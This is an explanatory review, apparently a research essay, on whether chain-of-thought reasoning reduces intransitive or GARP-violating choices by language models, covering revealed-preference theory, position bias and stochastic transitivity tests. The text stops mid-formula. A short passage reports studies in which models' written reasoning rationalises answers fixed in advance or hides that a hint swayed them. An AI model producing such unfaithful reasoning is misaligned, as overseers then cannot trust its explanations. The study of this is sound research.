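# Does chain-of-thought reasoning make language models' pairwise and budget choices more consistent?

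## What do transitive choices, budget consistency and chain of thought mean?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and people now use them to make choices, such as which of two answers is better, which investment to pick, or how to split a sum of money. These choices can contradict one another. A model may choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A, or the way it divides a budget at one set of prices may be inconsistent with the way it divides the same budget at another. Many models can also write a chain of thought, which is text that works through a question before giving an answer. The question is whether writing one makes these contradictions rarer. Few studies have tested this directly by giving a model the same choices with and without reasoning.

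The few existing studies disagree. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports that models comply better with the basic axioms of rational choice when they think first. Two other papers study models that judge which of two texts is better. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports more contradictory triples with a chain of thought than without one. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports better consistency overall with a chain of thought, but more contradictions where the instructions were ambiguous.

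Part of the reason for the scarcity is technical. Some researchers read a model's preference from the probabilities that it assigns to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its answer. This method is precise and takes little compute, but it leaves no room for reasoning, which would have to come before the answer. For this reason, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran all five of their models without reasoning in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, and left open whether reasoning would make the choices more orderly.

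### Pairwise choices and cycles

A pairwise choice is a question about which of two options someone prefers. Suppose a woman picks tea over coffee, and coffee over orange juice. Transitivity requires her to pick tea over juice. If she picks juice, her answers form a cycle in which tea beats coffee, coffee beats juice, and juice beats tea. No ranking of the three drinks fits these answers, because she has turned down whichever drink is ranked first for another. Three questions with two possible answers each allow eight patterns of answers. Six match a ranking, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction.

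The notation x ≽ y means "x is at least as good as y". Preferences are transitive if, for any three options x, y and z, x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z. If the chooser can also compare every pair of options (completeness), then, as Wasson and colleagues set out, there is a utility function u that gives each option a number, such that x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 5, 0 represent the same preferences. No such function exists for a cycle, because it would need u(tea) > u(coffee) > u(juice) > u(tea).

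Language models do produce cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave several models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. One model, gpt-oss-20b, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

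With more than three options, researchers usually check triples of options for cycles. If a chooser has answered every pair without ties, this is enough to detect inconsistency, because any set of answers that contains a longer cycle also contains a cycle of three. Seven options give 21 pairs and 35 triples. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability that a random triple forms a cycle, so lower is better, while Tak and colleagues use the share of triples that are transitive, so higher is better.

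Such figures depend heavily on which options go into the triples. One sample triple in Tak and colleagues is a lie that saves a life, a truth that results in a death, and a silence that results in a death. A model that always picks the lie cannot produce a cycle here, however it ranks the other two. Their questions also permit the answer "indifferent", so transitivity can also fail if a model is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but strictly prefers A to C. And a cycle may come from noise or position bias (a tendency to pick an option because of where it appears in the question) rather than from a settled preference.

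### Budget tasks and GARP

In a budget task, the chooser repeatedly divides a fixed budget between goods whose prices change from round to round. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), in *GARP for Kids*, gave a version of this task to schoolchildren and undergraduates. Each participant got 11 lists of bundles, made up of bags of potato chips and boxes of juice, and circled a favourite on each list. The experimenters then picked one list and gave the participant the bundle circled on it. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) used a comparable design with four language models, each making 25 decisions about dividing money. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) applied the same kind of test to answers on a survey that models took repeatedly, with different but overlapping sets of permitted answers.

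Economists check whether such data satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. Let p_t be the prices in round t and x_t the bundle the chooser bought in that round. The money spent is p_t · x_t, which is each price times the quantity bought, added up. If another bundle x_s would have cost no more at those prices (p_t · x_s ≤ p_t · x_t), the chooser could have bought x_s but took x_t, so x_t is directly revealed preferred to x_s. If x_t is revealed preferred to x_r, and x_r to x_s, then x_t is revealed preferred to x_s through a chain. The chain can have any number of links.

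GARP requires that if x_t is revealed preferred to x_s, directly or through a chain, then the chooser never bought x_s when x_t cost strictly less. In symbols, p_s · x_t < p_s · x_s must not hold.

The word "strictly" matters because the chooser may have been indifferent between x_t and x_s if they cost exactly the same, and GARP allows that. If x_t was cheaper, the chooser could have bought it plus a little more of something. Assuming that more is better, this larger bundle is better than x_t, which was already at least as good as x_s, so the chooser passed up a better bundle by choosing x_s.

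A small example has a model spend a budget of 10 on two goods, in two rounds.

| Round | Prices | Bundle bought | Money spent | Cost of the other round's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

In round 1, the model pays 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10 for the bundle (2, 4), although it could have bought (4, 2) for 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8. In round 2, it buys (4, 2) at prices where (2, 4) would have cost only 8, so the two choices contradict each other. The purchases also look odd because in both rounds the model bought more of the more expensive good.

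If it had bought (6, 2) in round 1 and (2, 6) in round 2, it would again have spent 10 each time. But each bundle costs 14 at the other round's prices, so it could not have afforded either one in the other round, and the two choices cannot contradict each other. A budget task can reveal inconsistent choices only if its budgets overlap enough for a bundle chosen in one round to be affordable in another.

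A record either satisfies GARP or fails it, and the usual measure of how badly it fails is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which runs from 0 to 1. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which proposes using such axioms to evaluate and train AI systems, defines the index by tightening the budgets. For a number e between 0 and 1, x_t counts as revealed preferred to x_s only if x_s would have cost no more than e times the money spent in round t. As e falls, fewer comparisons count, and at some point the contradictions disappear. The CCEI is the largest e at which there are no contradictions (strictly, the upper limit of such values).

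In the example, setting e = 0.9 reduces each budget from 10 to 9. The rejected bundles cost 8, so both comparisons still count and the violation remains. At e = 0.8, each budget falls to 8, so neither rejected bundle costs less than its reduced budget and the violation disappears. The CCEI is therefore 0.8. Harbaugh and colleagues interpret one minus the CCEI as the share of income the chooser wasted through inconsistent choices, which here is 20%.

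Even quite poor records score high on the index. In the chips-and-juice experiment, second graders (about seven years old) had an average of 4.3 choices out of 11 involved in a violation, compared with 2.0 for undergraduates, yet their average scores were nearly the same, 0.93 and 0.94. Simulated choosers who picked at random from each list averaged 8.9 violations and still scored about 0.65. The four language models in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* averaged between 0.953 and 1.000, so reasoning could raise their scores on that test only slightly. A perfect score is also limited as evidence, since a chooser can earn one by following a simple rule.

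### Afriat's theorem

Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists could study rational choice through observed purchases alone, and Sidney Afriat (1967) and Hal Varian (1982) worked out the conditions those purchases must meet. Three conditions on a finite record of budget choices are equivalent under Afriat's theorem, as Andrews states it: (1) the record satisfies GARP; (2) there is a continuous, concave utility function, never falling as quantities rise, that every choice in the record maximises within its budget; and (3) there are numbers u_t and λ_t for each round, with every λ_t positive, such that u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t) for every pair of rounds. Because of the third condition, a computer can test whether such a utility function exists by checking a finite list of inequalities. For the two rounds above, the inequalities are u_2 − u_1 ≤ −2λ_1 and u_1 − u_2 ≤ −2λ_2. Adding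 them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible when both λs are positive, so no such utility function fits. When a record does satisfy GARP, many different utility functions usually fit it, and the theorem does not determine a unique one.

### How the two tests relate

Both tests look for loops in a preference relation. In a pairwise test, the chooser compares the options directly. In a budget task, the researcher infers the comparison from what the chooser could afford. For example, if the chooser buys the bundle (2, 4) when (4, 2) was also within the budget, the researcher infers a preference for (2, 4). One purchase ranks the chosen bundle against everything else within the budget, but the inference relies on the assumption that more is better, which a pairwise test doesn't need.

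The tests also differ in how many choices a violation takes. Two budget decisions are enough to violate GARP, as the example shows, but a cycle in pairwise choices needs at least three. Two pairwise answers can contradict each other only if the model answers the same question in two ways, which researchers normally attribute to noise or to the order of the options. A model could therefore pass one test and fail the other, so evidence that reasoning reduces cycles is at best indirect evidence that it reduces GARP violations.

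### Three things that studies call reasoning

A reasoning prompt is an instruction that makes an ordinary model write a chain of thought. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to choose between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later, and added "Think step by step, and explain your decision". An explanation can influence the answer only if it comes first, because a language model produces its text one token at a time, each depending on those before it. The 2023 experiment also edited the conversation history so that GPT-4 appeared to have agreed to explain first and choose afterwards. The chain-of-thought condition in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* likewise requires the reasoning before the verdict. One drawback of any reasoning prompt is that it changes the wording of the question, and models are sensitive to wording.

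A reasoning switch is a setting that turns a model's built-in chain of thought on or off. The trained model stays the same, and the exact wording of the question can too. Tak and colleagues used the switch in Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Commercial systems often let users adjust the amount of reasoning instead. Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off in Google's Gemini by setting its thinking budget to zero.

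Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs), to produce a long chain of thought before answering. Researchers compare these models with ordinary ones. The comparison is fairly close when both are versions of the same model, like the thinking and instruction-following versions of Olmo3 in Tak and colleagues. It is much looser when the models come from different developers, as when Wang and colleagues split their 20 models into thinking and non-thinking ones to analyse how often they chose the shorter of two tasks. Even versions of the same model are trained differently, so a gap in consistency could come entirely from the training rather than from the text the model writes before a particular answer.

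Some experiments combine prompting with a model's built-in reasoning. The reasoning condition in *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), one of the larger tests of this kind, changed the prompt and also turned on the model's own reasoning setting where it had one. This design can show whether the two changes together make a difference, but not which one was responsible.

### Why consistency matters

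If a record contains a cycle or violates GARP, no single utility function describes it, which is a problem for anyone trying to predict the model's next choice. Ajayi and colleagues argue that people have little basis for trusting a model if they cannot tell from its choice in one situation what it would choose in a related one. Consistent choices are not necessarily good, since a model could consistently pursue a terrible goal.

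The other worry is that someone could exploit cyclic preferences. Suppose the woman with the drinks has a coffee and will pay a cent to swap any drink for one she prefers. A trader sells her tea for the coffee, then juice for the tea, then coffee for the juice. She has her coffee back but is three cents poorer, and given her preferences, the trader can repeat the same swaps. Economists call this a money pump. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that when a person hands decisions to a model whose choices cycle, a counterparty can use the cycle to take that person's money.

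A trader could exploit GARP violations in the same way. In the worked example, the trader could buy (4, 2) for 8 at the first round's prices and sell it to the model for 10 at the second round's. The trader could also buy (2, 4) for 8 at the second round's prices and sell it to the model for 10 at the first round's. The trader would make a profit of 4 on the 20 that the model spends. Andrews describes indices based on this idea. They measure how much money an adversary could in principle extract, and they are above zero exactly when GARP fails.

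## Why might written reasoning remove contradictions, and why might it add them?

Pairwise tests usually put each question to the model in a separate conversation. When the model compares B with C, its earlier choice of A over B is not in the context, so it cannot detect or correct a contradiction, however long it reasons. Reasoning could still make the answers more consistent if every chain of thought used the same scale or rule, but it could just as well make them less consistent if each one weighed the options differently.

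### One scale for every option

A model choosing between a certain $5 and a 10% chance of $100 may write in its reasoning that the gamble is worth $10 on average, and take it. If it calculates the expected value of every option this way and always picks the larger, its choices follow a utility function, so they cannot form a cycle. Any other scale also prevents cycles, as long as an option keeps the same number whatever the model compares it with.

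There is some evidence for each half of this idea. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3's choices move towards expected value when it thinks first. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that judges scoring each text separately produced negligible intransitivity compared with judges that saw texts in pairs. That doesn't show that a judge comparing two texts would score them on a common scale if it reasoned.

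The number also has to stay the same from one conversation to the next. A gamble's expected value does, but a model that rates jokes might give the same joke a 7 in one conversation and a 5 in another. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, studied a chooser who draws a fresh value for each option at every comparison. Suppose C always scores 2, B scores 3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0, and A scores 4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 1. Then A beats B with probability 5/9, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 2/3. The three answers form a cycle in one direction with probability 20/81 and in the other with probability 4/81, for a total of 8/27, or about 30%. Rubinstein and Segal proved that this is the maximum for three options. It is slightly higher than the 25% chance of a cycle when each answer is a coin flip.

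If this mechanism is at work, reasoning should remove most cycles when the options come with the numbers needed to rank them, and fewer when the model has to make up a score. Researchers could also check the chains of thought to see whether an option gets the same number each time.

### Arithmetic in budget tasks

In a budget task, a model can have a consistent plan and still violate GARP by miscalculating. Suppose it plans to spend half of a budget of 144 on each of two goods. At prices (3, 3) it should buy (24, 24), and at prices (2, 4) it should buy (36, 18). These choices are consistent because (36, 18) would have cost 162 at the first prices, which is over budget.

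Now suppose that in the second round the model divides 72 by the wrong price, buys 18 units of the first good instead of 36, and spends the rest on the second. It ends up with (18, 27), although it could have bought (24, 24) for the same 144. In the first round it bought (24, 24) when (18, 27) would have cost only 135, so this one error makes the model's choices violate GARP.

Writing out the calculation would plausibly prevent arithmetic slips. If these slips are the main cause of violations, violations without reasoning should be concentrated in rounds where the prices make the arithmetic hard. A calculator, or a menu of bundles with their costs already calculated, should then help about as much as reasoning does. Better arithmetic would not help a model that changes its spending rule from round to round.

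### One rule, recalled each time

Many choices involve no calculation, but a model could still recall a rule and apply it to every pair. In the Moral Machine dilemmas, for example, it might always save the younger person. Since ages have an order, this rule cannot produce a cycle. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five frontier models with their thinking mode on and off. Thinking reduced demographic inconsistency (roughly, verdicts that change with who the people in the scenario are) in three models and increased it in none. This fits the explanation but supports it only weakly, because demographic inconsistency is not the same as a cycle. The amount of reasoning also varied, from an average of 33 tokens per call for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

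A direct test would state the rule in the prompt and have the model answer without written reasoning. If reasoning works by recalling the rule, this should remove about as many cycles as reasoning does.

### Tversky's account of cycles

Some rules produce cycles even when the chooser applies them perfectly. Tversky's (1969) classic paper on human choice, *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than three points, the employer picks the one with the higher score, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose three applicants have IQ scores of 115, 117 and 119, and seven, three and zero years of experience, respectively. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because the scores in each pair are only two points apart and experience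 decides. But the employer prefers the third to the first, because their scores are four points apart. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder.

He tested it on eight Harvard students, selected from 18 because their choices in a preliminary session suggested that they might use such a rule. They chose between pairs of five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The cards showed the odds as a black sector on a disc rather than as numbers, so the students could not calculate expected values. Each student faced every pair 20 times over five weeks. The first student picked the gamble with the higher payoff 75% to 85% of the time when the two gambles were next to each other in the series, but only 15% of the time when they were at opposite ends. The majority choices of six of the eight students violated transitivity, and for five of them the violation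 was statistically significant.

One student explained afterwards that he went by the payoff when the gambles were close together and by the probability when they were far apart. Asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." This rule leads to cycles, even though his explanation of it would look sensible in a chain of thought.

Psychologists still dispute how common this is in people. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) note in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because of his statistical analysis. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences in individuals is lacking. Such rules produce cycles as a matter of arithmetic, so the dispute is about whether people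 follow them.

Tversky also gave a more general account, in which the chooser compares the options one attribute at a time and adds up the advantages. Option x beats option y if

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) > 0,

where uᵢ is an option's value on attribute i, and φᵢ determines how much a difference on that attribute counts. If each φᵢ simply multiplies the difference by a weight, the sum equals the total score of x minus the total score of y. The chooser is then using a single scale after all, and cycles are impossible. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes this is the only case that guarantees transitivity. If small differences count for less than their share, as in the IQ rule, there will be a cycle somewhere among the possible options, though not necessarily among the ones in a given test.

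The effect therefore depends on how the chain of thought is organised. Tversky expected people to evaluate each option separately when shown one option at a time, and to compare attributes when shown one attribute at a time. Researchers could test this on models by telling one group to assess each option fully before comparing, and another to compare the options one attribute at a time. The second group should produce more cycles. Tversky's gambles would also make a good test if the odds were given as numbers. The expected value rises steadily from $1.46 for the gamble with the highest payoff to $1.83 for the one with the lowest, so a model that calculates it will always choose the lower payoff. A model that ignores small differences in the odds will reproduce the students' cycles.

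### A different criterion in each conversation

Even if every chain of thought uses a good rule, the answers can conflict when the rules differ. Suppose a model helps someone choose between three flats by comparing two at a time, and uses one of three criteria for each comparison.

| Criterion | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Size | B, C, A | B | B | C |
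| Commute | C, A, B | A | C | C |

If the model draws a criterion at random for each pair, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. All three happen together with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the opposite cycle has probability (1/3)³ = 1/27. The three answers therefore form a cycle 9/27 = 1/3 of the time, compared with 1/4 for coin flips. If the model used any single criterion for all three pairs, there would be no cycles.

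Rubinstein and Segal showed that this process produces a cycle at most a third of the time, whatever the rankings and the probabilities of drawing them. Let s be the sum of the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Every ranking contains one or two of these three results, so s lies between 1 and 2. The probability of a cycle is at most (s³ + (3 − s)³)/27, which is largest at the ends of that range, where it equals (8 + 1)/27 = 1/3. So if a model's answers, each from a separate conversation, form a cycle on a triple clearly more than a third of the time, the model can't just be drawing a ranking at random for each pair. It might be following a rule like the employer's, which yields the same cycle every time.

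Whether reasoning adds or removes cycles depends on how the model chooses without it. A model that always goes by rent when it answers immediately, but goes by each of the three criteria equally often when it reasons, would go from never producing a cycle to producing one a third of the time. If reasoning led it to rent in 80% of conversations and to each of the other two criteria in 10%, it would produce a cycle 17% of the time. A model that picks almost at random without reasoning could become much more consistent if reasoning usually leads it to the same criterion.

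The table is also an example of Condorcet's voting paradox. If the three criteria were three voters with those rankings, a majority of two to one would prefer A to B, another would prefer B to C, and a third would prefer C to A. The group's preferences would form a cycle although each voter's are consistent. Researchers who ask a model each question many times and record the most frequent answer are in effect holding such a vote. If the model were equally likely to use each criterion, they would almost always find the cycle, given enough repetitions. With the 80/10/10 split they would find no cycle, because the most frequent answer would always follow the ranking by rent.

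A single chooser can also hold this vote within one decision, by counting the attributes on which each option wins. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) describes a 1954 experiment in which Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners. One was very intelligent, plain and well off, another was intelligent, very good looking and poor, and the last was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. Each candidate beats one rival on two of the three attributes and loses to the other on two. Seventeen students gave cyclic answers, and all 17 cycles ran in the direction that counting attributes predicts. Of the other 45, 21 ranked the candidates by intelligence. A chain of thought that lists pros and cons and counts them could produce the same cycle in every set of answers, so more thorough reasoning is not necessarily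 more consistent.

There is indirect evidence that language models switch criteria. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that changing one of the first words of a chain of thought, such as "Okay" or "To", could greatly change its structure, length and accuracy on the same mathematics problem. If such a small change can redirect reasoning about a problem with one right answer, it could plausibly redirect reasoning about which flat is better. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* attributes some of its judges' cycles to "latent comparison criteria". Chawla and colleagues find that a mixture of several rankings often fits models' choices better than a single ranking.

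The chains of thought could show whether switching criteria causes cycles. If it does, the three chains for a cyclic triple should use different criteria more often than those for a transitive one. Naming a criterion in the prompt should then remove most of the cycles, and so should asking all three questions in one conversation, where the earlier reasoning stays in the context.

### Text that changes nothing

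The chain of thought may also have no effect because something else has already determined the answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models deciding whether to call an external tool. A simple classifier could read the decision from the model's internal activations with high confidence before the answer, and in some cases before the first word of reasoning. Altering those activations flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the chain of thought often justified the new decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports similar results for models' final answers. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026), a hint in the question led models to switch to the hinted option and write a justification that didn't mention the hint.

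Some reasoning works differently. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) interrupted models after each step and asked for the answer immediately. The answer was not available early on and emerged gradually. A model may well need the text when it has to work something out, which would favour the arithmetic explanation for budget tasks, but a simple preference between two options may need no working out.

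Reasoning can change many triples even when it changes few answers, because each triple contains three answers. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that 70% to 97% of models' decisions to refuse or answer a request stayed the same with thinking. If pairwise choices behaved the same way and changed independently, between 9% and 66% of triples would contain at least one changed answer.

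An option's position is one thing that could fix a choice in advance. Buchanan and Foster showed seven models pairs of portfolios in both orders, without reasoning. When one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk, position decided none of 1,260 comparisons. Position decided 14% of comparisons when the higher return came with higher risk, and 42% when the model found the two portfolios about equally attractive. They then told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, and position bias grew. In Llama 3.1 8B, their estimate of the bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63, which corresponds to picking the first of two equally good portfolios 93% of the time instead of 54%. The bias also increased in two other models, and in Qwen3 8B it changed from a mild preference for the first option to a stronger one for the second. All four models became more decisive, but the influence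 of position grew proportionally more than that of the portfolios' merits. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may rationalise the position bias.

If reasoning merely justifies choices that are already fixed, the same triples should be cyclic with and without it, and swapping the order of the options should reverse the answer as often with reasoning as without. An unchanged average rate of cycles would not be enough to show this, since reasoning could remove some cycles and create as many new ones.

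## How can a genuine cycle be told from noise or position bias?

Suppose a model ranks three options A, B, C, in that order, and each of its answers matches the ranking with probability p, independently of the others. The answers form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A if the first two match the ranking and the third does not, which has probability p²(1 − p). They form the opposite cycle if only the answer about A and C matches, which has probability p(1 − p)². Adding the two gives

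p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

If a model has a fixed ranking of three options and independently picks the higher-ranked one in each pair with probability p, its three choices form a cycle with probability p(1 − p). This is 25% at p = 0.5, where the ranking has no influence, 24% at 0.6, 9% at 0.9 and about 1% at 0.99.

A reasoning prompt that raised p from 0.8 to 0.95 would therefore cut the cycle rate from 16% to about 5% without changing the ranking. The model's answers would only have become more repeatable, but someone who saw just the two rates might conclude that its preferences had become more coherent.

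Noise can also produce many cycles in a larger test. With seven options and p = 0.9, about three of the 35 triples will be cyclic on average. Checking whether the cycles run in a consistent direction doesn't help much either, because random errors can favor one direction. At p = 0.9, they produce the first of the two cycles above nine times as often as the second.

A model can produce more cycles as its answers become more repeatable. Suppose its more likely answers are A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability q. Its answers then form a cycle with probability q³ + (1 − q)³, which is 28% at q = 0.6 and 73% at q = 0.9. More repeatable answers therefore lower the cycle rate when the likelier answers follow a ranking, and raise it when the likelier answers form a cycle.

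The obvious remedy is to ask each question many times and look for cycles among the majority answers. This can take a lot of repetitions. At p = 0.6, the wrong option wins a majority of 10 answers about 17% of the time, and a majority of 100 answers just under 2% of the time. A cycle that persists after enough repetition isn't random error around one ranking, but it could still come from a model that switches between several consistent rankings, as when each of the three criteria in the previous section ranks the flats differently.

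### Position bias

Repeating the questions doesn't remove position bias, because the bias is repeated too. Suppose a model always picks the first option it reads. If the questions are "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", it picks A, B and C, which is a cycle every time. If the last question is "A or C?" instead, it picks A, B and A, which fits the ranking A, B, C every time. Two of the eight ways to order the options within the three questions produce a cycle, so choosing the order at random would give this model a cycle rate of 25%, the same as coin flips.

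A model that always picks the first option will look perfectly transitive if the researcher always presents the options in the order of some master list. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) had five models compare pairs of answers to multiple-choice exam questions, showing each pair in both orders. The models picked the same answer both times for only 67% to 83% of pairs. Because the two orders disagreed so often, Zhao and colleagues scored transitivity separately for each order, and the models averaged between 89% and 97%, compared with 59% for random answers. A model that always picked the first option would score 100% on this transitivity test, even though it would never pick the same answer in both orders.

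Asking in both orders and averaging the results corrects for the simplest kind of position bias. Suppose a model would pick A over B 73% of the time if position had no effect, but being first multiplies an option's odds by 20. The model then picks A about 98% of the time when A comes first and 12% of the time when A comes second. The average is 55%, which still shows a preference for A. This works for a bias of any strength, as long as it multiplies the odds by the same factor for every pair. But a fairly clear preference now looks like a near tie, so the researcher needs many more repetitions to be sure which option the model prefers. A model that always picks the first option would average exactly 50% on every pair, and whether it counts as transitive depends on how the researcher treats ties.

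Averaging over the two presentation orders doesn't help if the model follows a different ranking in each, and it can create a cycle. Wasson and colleagues give an example of this for averaging in general. Suppose that in one order the model picks A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.6, and A over C with probability 0.9. These choices follow the ranking A, B, C. In the other order, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which follow the ranking B, C, A. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so on average the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

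### Three conditions on choice probabilities

A model's answers vary, so researchers usually test conditions on its choice probabilities rather than on single answers. P(A,B) is the probability that the model picks A over B.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires the majority answers to fit a ranking. If P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least one half, then P(A,C) must be too.

If A ranks above B and B above C, strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A,C) to be at least as large as the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C). A and C are further apart than the items in either of the other pairs, so the choice between them should be at least as easy.

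The third condition allows the model to draw a fresh ranking for every question. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. The rankings that satisfy the first two comparisons therefore can't be more common than those that satisfy the third, which leads to the triangle inequality:

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

If this holds for every ordering of every triple and there are no more than five options, some mixture of rankings fits the probabilities exactly. With six or more options, further conditions must also hold.

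These conditions can disagree, as a few made-up cases show.

| P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Weak | Strong | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | holds | holds | holds |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.65 | holds | fails | holds |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | holds | fails | fails |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | fails | fails | holds |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | fails | fails | fails |

The last two rows have the same majority answers, but only the more decisive model fails the mixture test. No triple can fail that test if all its probabilities lie between 1/3 and 2/3. If reasoning makes a model more decisive, as it did for the four models that Buchanan and Foster prompted to explain their answers, it could make failures more common even if every majority answer stayed the same.

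A failure of weak stochastic transitivity also doesn't prove by itself that a cycle is genuine. In Rubinstein and Segal's example from the previous section, the majority answers form a cycle even though every answer used the same scale. This can happen because the random variation in the options' values is lopsided, and it can't happen with the symmetric, bell-shaped noise that most statistical models assume.

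### Tests on gambles and moral choices

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture condition on ten of Meta's open Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Half were base models, which only continue text, and half were chat or instruct models, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions. The models chose between pairs of gambles from five sets of five, and three of the sets came from Tversky's work. The researchers presented each pair in six formats (for example, with the odds as fractions or as percentages), in both orders and with ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in total. The models had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason first.

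For each model, gamble set and format, Song and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor for each condition. This is the probability of the observed answers if the condition holds, divided by their probability if the choice probabilities can take any values. They counted a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence of a violation and a value above 3.16 as substantial evidence for the condition. Of 600 Bayes factors, 11 indicated a violation, ten for the mixture condition and one for weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

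Position bias could produce much of this apparently strong evidence that the models are transitive. A model that always picked the first gamble would choose each gamble in 10 of the 20 answers for a pair, since the researchers pooled the two orders. Choice probabilities of one half for every pair are at the centre of the range that a mixture of rankings can produce, so this model would get a Bayes factor of nearly 20 in favour of the mixture condition even though its choices didn't depend on the gambles. Its Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity would be about 1, which is inconclusive. The mixture condition was the better supported of the two for nearly all the models, and we can't tell from the published counts of violations how many of the models had preferences among the gambles.

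Song and colleagues suspect that the chat and instruct versions violated the mixture condition because the additional training made their answers more varied. But the violations could equally mean that these versions were more decisive, since answers close to 50:50 can't violate the condition, by the same arithmetic.

Wasson and colleagues avoided sampling error by reading the choice probabilities directly from the model's first token. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations represented seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and physical care, and came in six sets of differing severity. With two orders of presentation, this gave 12 sets of 21 probabilities per model, or 60 sets in all. Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 of the 60, far more than expected by chance, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of majority answers over seven options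 fit a ranking. But only eight sets followed a ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair, six of them from GPT-5.2, and only 13 fitted any mixture of rankings.

Swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking (or the set of violations, where there was no ranking) in 26 of 30 cases. In one set for Grok, xAI's model, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad, and most of the other principles also changed places. Position bias would produce a near-complete reversal like this if the order of the options followed a fixed list, so some of the 36 passes may reflect position bias more than moral judgment.

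Pooling the data hid all this. After averaging over severity and order, four of the five models satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture condition, and their rankings were almost identical. Google's Gemini had not satisfied the mixture condition in any of its 12 separate sets. The pooled rankings for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of the rankings from their separate sets. Averaging can easily make data satisfy the mixture condition, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture, and an average of sets that fail can also fall within the permitted range.

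Reasoning was off throughout, and repeating the experiment with it on would mean sampling many complete responses, which brings the sampling error back.

### One noisy ranking

The best-known claim that models have coherent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which outcome the model preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. The prompt told the model to respond with only "A" or "B", so the models wrote no reasoning before choosing.

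They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each outcome x has a utility that varies from one question to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. This gives

P(x,y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

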